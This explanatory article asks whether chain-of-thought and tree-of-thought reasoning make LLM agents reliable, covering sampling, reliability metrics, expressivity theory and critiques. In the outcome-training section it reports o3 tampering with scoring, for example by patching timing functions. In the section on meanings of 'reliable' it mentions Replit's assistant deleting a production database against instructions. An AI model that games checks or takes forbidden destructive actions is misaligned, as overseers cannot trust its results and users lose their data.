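# Whether Chain-of-Thought and Tree-of-Thought Reasoning Makes LLM Agents Reliable

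## How an agent's reasoning is generated and how reliability is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a database query or a code edit, receives the result, and outputs another action, until the task is over. Agents commonly write out reasoning before they act, and some search over several lines of reasoning before choosing one. Researchers disagree about how reliable either practice makes an agent, partly over facts and partly because people use the word "reliable" for different things.

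### From token probabilities to text

Each piece of text is a token: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The result is the token distribution. For a token *i* with score *s*ᵢ,

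$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example. A customer-service agent has read the words "refund order please", and its vocabulary holds only four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probabilities at three temperatures are:

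| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

To sample a token, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each possible token and as long as that token's probability. It then draws a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose interval contains it. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.5 leads the agent to look up the order, 0.7 to escalate the case, and 0.99 to deny the request, which happens about one time in fifty. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new distribution, and the software draws again.

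The exponential function is never zero, so every token has some chance of being chosen at any temperature above zero. Many systems therefore exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities total at least *p*. Both methods exclude tokens based on probability, regardless of whether a token begins a harmful action.

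At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, this produces the same output every time, as does sampling with a fixed seed (the starting point of the random-number generator) if all other conditions are also fixed. In practice, those conditions are hard to fix because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one fixed prompt on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, under greedy decoding. When the prompt ran in a batch of eight identical copies, the output differed from the run-alone output starting at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128, it matched the run-alone output. The test shows that batching can change the output, but not how often this happens.

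*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a larger test, which ran one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy was up to 9% with a 16-bit number format and almost zero with a 32-bit format. In reasoning models, the two most probable tokens are often nearly tied, so a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

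Greedy decoding would do little to make an agent reliable even on perfectly deterministic hardware, since a model that repeats its answers also repeats its wrong ones. Developers have also largely lost control of temperature, the setting used for greedy decoding, on some current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and some values return an error.

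### The agent loop

Around the model sits ordinary code, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness. It builds the prompt, carries out the model's tool calls and feeds back the results. Hydari and Iqbal write one turn of the loop as

$$S \rightarrow Y \rightarrow A \rightarrow O \rightarrow S'$$

The state *S* consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world. Given *S*, the model samples a text *Y*, the harness parses *Y* into an action *A*, and the environment returns an observation *O*. All of this goes into the new state *S′*, and the next turn begins.

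In a refund dispute, the model might write two sentences of reasoning and then call the order-lookup tool, which returns a delivery date that the model reads on its next turn. In another run, a different token early in the reasoning might lead the model to escalate the dispute without looking up the order. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on real software issues and found that runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, then follow different solution strategies. Sampling is only one cause of such differences. Web pages can also change between runs and requests can time out, even when the random seed is fixed.

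The reasoning in *Y* comes in several forms. One is chain-of-thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer or action. Users can get it from an ordinary model by prompting for the steps as well as the result.

A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), to write a long chain-of-thought before answering. Developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 can set how deep this thinking goes but cannot switch it off.

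Tree-of-thought is a search in which the model proposes several next reasoning steps, an evaluator (usually the same model) scores them, and the search continues from the best or backtracks. The proposals are sampled, so expanding the same state twice can yield different successors, which Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* is a complication that classical search algorithms do not have to handle.

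### What "still sampled" means

Call the prompt *x*, the reasoning *z* and the answer *y*. The model samples *z* given *x*, and then *y* given both. Many different reasoning texts could have come up, so the overall probability of an answer is an average over all of them, in which each text counts in proportion to its own probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this formula. It distinguishes the sum from the probability that the same model gives *y* without reasoning, which can be very different. Nobody can compute the sum for a real model because there are too many possible reasoning texts. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁹⁴ sequences, and a reasoning text may run to thousands of tokens. Researchers instead estimate the sum by running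 the model many times and counting how often it gives *y*.

According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), generating the reasoning *z* before the answer helps when the direct step from question to answer is harder to model than the two steps from question to reasoning and from both to answer. For example, few people can immediately give the product of two four-digit numbers, but most can do each line of the long multiplication.

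Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a model that answers directly is right 40% of the time. Let it reason first, and suppose that sound reasoning comes up 85% of the time and then gives the right answer in 98% of cases, while flawed reasoning makes up the other 15% and still stumbles on the right answer in 10% of cases. Then

$$0.85 \times 0.98 + 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.833 + 0.015 = 0.848$$

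or about 85%. The error rate has fallen from 60% to about 15% without any change to the model itself. The answer is still a random draw, from a much better distribution.

Of the remaining 15.2 percentage points of error, 13.5 come from flawed reasoning and only 1.7 from a wrong answer after sound reasoning. Making flawed reasoning rarer would therefore reduce the error most. If the reasoning were sound 95% of the time, the total probability of a correct answer would be about 94%, and if it were always sound, 98%. The error would be zero only if every reasoning text that could be generated had zero probability of leading to a wrong answer. How close training can bring these probabilities to zero has to be determined empirically, not from the formula.

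### Four meanings of "reliable"

The 85% in that example is average accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. Most benchmarks report this measure, and people usually mean it when they call a new model more reliable than the last.

Consistency is a different property, which measures whether the same agent gets the same outcome each time it attempts the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task, and average the result over tasks. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Because an agent that fails at everything also scores 1, the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

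People may also care less about how often an agent fails than about how badly. An agent that fails one request in ten by asking a needless question is easier to tolerate than one that deletes a customer database once in a thousand requests. The coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a narrow sense, to mean that the severity of failures is limited, and compute it as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

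A guarantee is a statement that a given failure cannot occur under stated assumptions. An estimate that the failure is rare is not a guarantee, however small the number. Even aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours is a rate rather than a guarantee. In *τ-bench*, a simulated customer-service desk for testing agents (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the booking software rejects any payment method that is not in the customer's profile, whatever text the model generates. Assuming the software is correct, no agent can pay with a card from outside the profile. The software does not check the baggage allowance, so the agent has to apply that rule itself and can get it wrong.

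### Counting successes over repeated runs

Two measures with confusingly similar names separate accuracy from consistency. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a service desk has to get the same request right every time. In code generation, by contrast, automated tests can pick out the one attempt that works, and pass@k is often the figure of interest. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* and its runs are independent,

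$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

If an agent succeeds on 75% of its runs, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is about 42%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* works out the pass^3 figure. The two measures are equal for a single run.

A benchmark has many tasks, and the order of calculation matters. As *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sets out, the power applies to each task separately, and the average over tasks comes afterwards. Two agents with the same average accuracy can therefore end up far apart:

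| Agent | Average accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 85% of the time on every task | 85% | over 99.9% | 27% |
| Always succeeds on 85% of tasks, never on the rest | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The 27% is 0.85 multiplied by itself eight times. Each agent has an advantage over the other. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developer can find them by testing and give them to someone else, but retrying them is useless. If the failures are spread evenly, any task may fail on any attempt, but a retry will probably succeed, provided that a person or an automated check can tell success from failure. Real agents fall in between. One coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had an average accuracy of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^5 would have been about 0.5%.

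Testers cannot observe *p* directly, so they estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs on a task succeed, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%.

When an agent succeeds in every run, the usual formula puts the uncertainty at zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that this does not establish a true success probability of one. An agent that fails one time in twenty still has about a 36% chance of completing twenty runs without a failure. More runs narrow the range of failure rates consistent with the record, but they cannot guarantee that the agent will always succeed.

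The question is whether writing out reasoning, or searching over it, makes an LLM agent reliable, and in which of these senses. Some researchers and developers say it does, because an agent that reasons before acting is right more often and can catch its own mistakes. Others accept these gains but argue that sampled reasoning can only make failures less frequent, not guarantee safe behaviour. A third group argues that safety has to be ensured by checks outside the model, which stop a bad action whatever reasoning led to it.

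## The view that reasoning makes agents more reliable

People who hold this view, many of them at the companies that build reasoning models, accept that a model samples its reasoning token by token, but they think this matters less than what the reasoning makes possible. A model that writes out intermediate steps can do computations it cannot do in a single pass, and training can make successful reasoning far more probable. They also cite what the models have achieved.

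### What written steps add to a transformer

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, networks that produce each token by passing the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text in parallel but needs the output of the layer below. Because the number of layers is fixed, a model that answers without reasoning first can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the question is.

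For some problems this is a serious restriction. One example is tracking the order of five cups through a long list of shuffles. A person can find the final order by writing down the arrangement after each shuffle, but that takes as many successive steps as there are shuffles. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this problem, known in mathematics as composing permutations of five elements, as one of its examples. Most theorists believe that no transformer can solve it for lists of every length if it must answer at once. A transformer can solve it if the number of intermediate tokens grows in proportion to the length of the list.

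Complexity theorists describe the restriction in terms of circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that transformers answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The class P, which is thought to be much larger, contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, such as finding a route through a network or solving a system of linear equations.

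Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far intermediate tokens extend a transformer's reach. Let *n* be the length of the input, *t*(*n*) the number of intermediate tokens, and CoT(*t*(*n*)) the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

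TIME(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. The tilde means that logarithmic factors do not count. According to the left side, one written token can do the work of one step of a Turing machine. The right side caps the gain, since a computer can reproduce whatever the transformer does in roughly the square of the total number of tokens. The results for different amounts of reasoning are:

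| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and somewhat more |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A short chain-of-thought adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

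Their proof constructs a transformer that uses the text it writes as working memory, which a fixed stack of layers lacks. To imitate a finite-state machine, such as one that tracks the five cups, the transformer writes the machine's current state as a token. The next state depends only on that token and the next item of input, and the attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that lets one position draw on others) can fetch both. A Turing machine also has a tape to read and write, so to imitate one, the transformer records in each token the new state, the symbol written and the direction the machine's head moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the latest step at which the head was there before, and reads off the symbol written then.

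The construction idealises real models. Its attention gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest, it uses a slightly generalised form of the usual normalisation step, and a position cannot attend to itself. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to represent positions in the text, whereas real hardware uses fixed formats, often of 16 bits. The precision assumption matters less than it seems, because Li and colleagues proved that transformers with constant precision and polynomially many steps can compute anything that polynomial-size circuits can, which includes all of P. The claim that direct answering is weaker also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and P are different classes, which, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has proved.

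For reliability, the larger gap is between what some transformer could do and what a trained one does. In the proof, the mathematician chooses the weights, and every token follows from the text with certainty. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive results do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively, and that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. If the conjecture holds, the theorems do establish that a model that answers without intermediate steps will get some long inputs wrong on problems like the cups, however well its developers train it. Writing out the steps removes that barrier, but training still has to make the right steps probable.

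### Training on outcomes

In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of documents, so the common sceptical claim that it only predicts likely text is a fair description of this stage. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training teaches models to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". OpenAI also says that reasoning makes models behave more safely, because it allows them to follow the company's policies.

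In the simplest version, developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model samples a batch of attempts at each problem *x*, and each attempt consists of reasoning *z* and an answer *y*. The program gives a reward *r* of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to increase the average reward *J*, by following the gradient

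$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z, y \mid x)\big]$$

where *b* is a baseline, commonly the average reward in the batch. An attempt that does better than the baseline becomes more probable, reasoning included, and one that does worse becomes less probable. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. If attempts that double-check their arithmetic succeed more often than others, double-checking becomes more common.

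A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Some training recipes penalise the model for moving away from its original distribution *p*₀. With a penalty of strength *β*, the best possible distribution is

$$p^*(z,y \mid x) \propto p_0(z,y \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta}$$

If the original model solves a problem 20% of the time and *β* is 0.25, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by *e*⁴, or about 55, which raises the success rate to 93%. Real training only approximates this optimum, and comes closest on problems that resemble the training problems. Still, the probability such a model assigns to a token depends on whether similar tokens led to correct answers, as well as on how often people write them.

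Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, thinks the sceptics underrate even pretraining. In a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reported by The Decoder, he compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied at enormous scale produces complex abilities. As evidence, he said that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in AI planning at Arizona State University, agrees that reasoning models work but explains their success differently. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati suggests that a model absorbs enough examples of what solution steps look like to assemble a plausible result, usually without learning the underlying procedure. Under both explanations, a model should be highly accurate on problems close to its training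 set. On unfamiliar or much longer problems, it should keep succeeding if it has learned the procedure but start to fail if it relies on resemblance.

Outcome training also depends on the quality of the check, since it rewards whatever passes. According to the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the evaluation group METR found that o3, a reasoning model, tried to cheat the scoring in roughly 1% of task attempts. On a task to make a piece of code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by patching the timing functions to record an implausibly short time. A developer who saw only the scores would have counted these runs as successes.

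### From word problems to an open conjecture

The early evidence came from changing the prompts given to ordinary models. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of prompt, each with eight example questions before the new one. One gave bare answers to the examples, and the other gave worked solutions. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the worked solutions more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models well below 100 billion parameters did not benefit. They wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than with bare answers. On problems that need only one step, the gain was tiny or negative, as expected if the benefit comes from doing operations in sequence.

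Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or gave its reasoning only after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at New York University later found that dots can replace readable reasoning, so the result does not hold for every model. Wei's team also read 50 solutions with correct answers from one model and found sound reasoning in 48. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were almost right, with a slip such as a calculation error or a missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

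Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write such steps without examples to copy. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, pointed out that in OpenAI's chart for o1, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the computation doubled. Improvements were therefore dependable, but each required more additional computation than the last.

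Defenders of this view most readily cite a result from May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had settled the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that, for large *n*, a carefully spaced grid gives slightly more pairs than a grid with unit spacing. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the maximum would grow as *n* to a power that approaches 1. The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

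Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers. The model replaced them with richer number systems that form a grid in many dimensions, and projected that grid onto the plane. Mathematicians already had the necessary tools in another field, algebraic number theory. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or connected it to a program for searching proof strategies. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model produced hundreds of pages of logic and calculation. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Thomas Bloom called the original version "completely valid", though people later improved it a good deal.

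A proof of this kind is strong evidence about sequential reasoning, because one bad step can invalidate the whole argument. Defenders can fairly say that sampling did not stop the model from producing a long argument without a fatal error. The mathematicians were more divided about how much insight it took. Timothy Gowers wrote in the same collection that it was easier to imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky than finding a proof that way, but he stressed that this might not be what happened. Bloom attributed the result to the model's persistence on paths that people would dismiss, combined with its wide technical knowledge. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because it seemed too likely to waste time.

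OpenAI also measured how often its model could repeat the result. Even with the largest token budget, the model solved the problem only half the time, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. If attempts are independent, five of them will include at least one success 97% of the time (pass@5), but all five will succeed only 3% of the time (pass^5). Mathematicians can check the proofs and discard the bad ones. An agent that deletes files or sends payments may not get that chance, so a 50% success rate would be terrible for such work.

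### Bubeck's defence

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician who leads OpenAI's work in the field, told Scientific American that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new in the proof and "just executed like an amazing mathematician." When Quanta Magazine asked whether outside software such as Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, had helped verify the result, he replied that the model reasons as a person would, and "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". Outsiders cannot fully check that comparison because OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's chain-of-thought.

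Bubeck also rejected the best-known evidence against reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, found that reasoning models' accuracy on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi collapsed completely once the puzzles became complex enough. Bubeck called the results "wrong", blamed a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

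Outsiders can test that claim, but in the essay Bubeck reported no new run of Apple's puzzles and said only that it would be interesting to revisit them. Kambhampati thinks Apple had exposed the limit of how far a model can follow a procedure, and that newer models have pushed this limit outwards, though unevenly. If he is right, a newer model could pass every puzzle in Apple's set and still fail on a longer one. Tests that keep lengthening a task would settle this better than a rerun at the original sizes. In any case, the 2025 results are poor evidence about the models people use now.

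### Diminishing returns and factual errors

One objection is that chain-of-thought is no longer worthwhile. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, asked several models the same difficult science questions many times, with and without an instruction to think step by step. With the instruction, models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer.

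The result for reasoning models is weak evidence against the view, because those models were already reasoning in both conditions. It shows that asking them to reason again mostly wastes time. The extra variability in the other models is a bigger problem for anyone who wants an agent to behave the same way on every run. A prompt can raise a model's average score and still cause it to miss questions it used to get right.

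Factual recall is a harder problem. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and in their system card it compared them with the older reasoning model o1 on two sets of short factual questions. PersonQA covers public facts about people, and SimpleQA covers a wide range of topics. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
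| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 was right more often than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI suggested that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones, but said the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's results to the model's size, since smaller models know less.

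o3 also seems to have been less selective about when to answer. If both rates are shares of all questions, as the SimpleQA columns seem to indicate by adding up to between 91% and 100%, then o1 left 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. Of the questions they answered, o1 got about 25% wrong and o3 about 36%. Across all questions, o3's rate of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its rate of wrong answers was 17 points higher.

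Because o1 is also a reasoning model, the comparison cannot show that reasoning causes hallucination. It does show that a newer, generally more capable reasoning model can be less reliable in an important respect. Reasoning plausibly helps less here than in mathematics because a model can work out a product from the rules of arithmetic but not a stranger's birthplace. Outcome training could even increase hallucination, since guessing is never worse than answering "I don't know" if that answer and a wrong one both earn zero.

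Later models have done better, though not steadily. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2, and Aigazine reported its figures for prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 1.1% of claims were incorrect for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%. These prompts are much easier than PersonQA, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show how far hallucination has fallen since o3.

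The figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are difficult to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the model's system card how it ran its evaluations, citing the internal hallucination benchmark in particular. OpenAI notes in its launch post that the scores are the maximum at any effort setting, so a user who keeps to one setting may get a lower score on any given test.

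## The view that sampled reasoning cannot guarantee safety

Critics who hold this view usually accept that reasoning makes agents more accurate, but they argue that no amount of it can rule out a harmful action as long as the model samples both the reasoning and the action. People often conflate their arguments. Yann LeCun argues that errors accumulate as a text gets longer. Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argue that some tasks need more computation than a model can perform. A simpler argument is that, because of the softmax formula, a model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. Only the softmax argument rules out a guarantee in general, and it doesn't show whether failures are common or so rare that nobody will ever see one.

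### Errors that accumulate with length

LeCun (2023) called autoregressive LLMs, which generate each token from the ones before it, "doomed". LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun (2025) restated the argument in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, the slides for a seminar at New York University, writing that such models "are not controllable" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

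The argument pictures all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, in which the correct answers form a small subtree. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the text out of that subtree. The text then stays inside with probability 1 − *e* at each token. If errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

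| Error probability per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the same decay as a half-life, the length at which the chance of a correct text falls to 50%. For an error probability of *e* per token, the half-life is about 0.69/*e* tokens, or about 70 tokens at 1% and 700 at 0.1%. A model with one-tenth the error probability can therefore write texts ten times as long with the same chance of being correct, but it still fails almost surely if the text is long enough.

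The algebra is sound, so the dispute is over the assumptions. Miranda lists three: *e* is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun's 2025 slide includes the words "assuming independence of errors", which the version in LeCun (2024) lacked. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts LeCun telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption.

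Independence matters less than it seems. Let *e*ₜ be the probability that token *t* goes wrong, given that every earlier token was right. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t)$$

holds exactly, whether or not errors are independent. LeCun's conclusion follows if *e*ₜ always stays above some fixed positive number. If it falls quickly enough, the product stops shrinking. With *e*ₜ = 0.01/*t*², for example, a text of any length is correct at least 98% of the time. Errors might become rarer in this way if the hard choices come early, as when a mathematician picks an approach and the details follow. They might also become more common, because a long text can lead the model into situations unlike anything in its training data. The formula cannot settle which of these happens.

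Whether the assumption about recovery holds depends on what counts as correct. Suppose a model writes a wrong line in its reasoning, notices the mistake two lines later and ends with the right answer. This text has failed if every token has to be right, but if only the answer matters, it never left the correct subtree. By that second standard, hardly any reasoning token makes a right answer impossible, because the model could still write that the last step was wrong, though it may not do so.

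Miranda suggests a different model for this case, in which a text can go off track and get back on. If a text on track goes off with probability *e* at each step, and a text off track gets back on with probability *r*, the long-run share of time on track is *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that share is about 91%, however long the text. Experiments are needed to determine which model describes real systems better.

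LeCun's formula fits some agent actions better than it fits tokens. An agent can correct a sentence in its reasoning, but it may not be able to restore a file it has deleted or recall a payment it has sent. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one.

The value of *e* also matters a great deal. OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem in about half its attempts at the largest token budget. Suppose each attempt took 100,000 tokens, which is only a guess. Even on LeCun's assumptions, the probability of a fatal error would be about seven in a million per token, less than a thousandth of the 1% used in the usual illustration.

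None of this bears directly on the claim that LLMs "are not controllable". A model with a tiny *e* would usually finish a long text correctly, but its operator still could not guarantee that it would follow a rule. LeCun's proposed alternative makes clearer what he means by control. The software uses a learned world model to predict the results of different sequences of actions, and searches for one that achieves a goal with the lowest total penalty. Fixed guardrail terms add a penalty to any plan with a forbidden predicted result. This is supposed to make the system safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

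By April 2026, LeCun had changed his emphasis. His slides for a lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), omit the compounding formula. He objects instead that LLM agents go straight from a situation to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". This objection is hard to reconcile with reasoning models, which can write out what they expect a command to do before they run it, although they also sample those predictions and can get them wrong.

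LeCun's design would also depend on predictions. If the world model wrongly predicted that an action was harmless, the guardrail would add no penalty and the action could go ahead. The 2025 slides allow for an unpredictable world by planning for the worst case, but a planner can only prepare for outcomes that its world model includes. The guarantee would cover the plan's predicted results, and its real results only as far as the predictions were right.

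### Tasks that need too much computation

LeCun's argument is about mistakes. In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Varin Sikka of Stanford University and Vishal Sikka of Vianai Systems argue that a model cannot do some tasks even if it makes no mistakes, because they require more computation than it can perform.

The Sikkas start from the number of operations in self-attention, which a transformer uses to compare the tokens in a text with one another. *N* tokens form about *N*² pairs, and each comparison involves lists of *d* numbers, so the number of operations is O(*N*²·*d*), meaning that it grows no faster than *N*²·*d*, apart from a constant factor. The Sikkas leave out another part of the calculation, which grows with *N*·*d*², because they think *N* is usually much larger than *d*.

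The amount of computation a model performs depends on the prompt's length, not its difficulty. When the Sikkas gave a small Llama model 17-token prompts, it performed 109,243,372,873 operations for each one, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem.

In Theorem 1, the Sikkas state that if a prompt of *N* tokens contains a task of complexity O(*n*³) or higher, where *n* is smaller than *N*, an LLM, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They use "hallucinate" broadly, to include a right answer that the model reached by accident without carrying out the task. Their proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result showing that computers can solve some problems in a given amount of time that they cannot solve in less. If a task needs more operations than the model performs, the model cannot have carried it out.

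A corollary extends this to verification. An LLM agent cannot reliably check another agent's solution to a task that is too complex for an LLM if the check is just as complex. The Sikkas' example is the travelling salesperson problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. To confirm that a 20-city route is the shortest by comparing it with every other, an agent would have to examine about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes.

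The examples are weaker than the theorem suggests. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps, which the Sikkas treat as beyond the bound. But the two matrices contain 2*n*² entries, so the length *N* of a prompt that includes them is at least 2*n*² tokens. *N*² is then at least 4*n*⁴, which is more than *n*³. The travelling salesperson figure also assumes brute force. Dynamic programming, a textbook method, finds the shortest route through 20 cities in roughly 400 million steps. Many checks are also much easier than the task. To check that a proposed route is under 500 kilometres, an agent only has to add up 20 distances.

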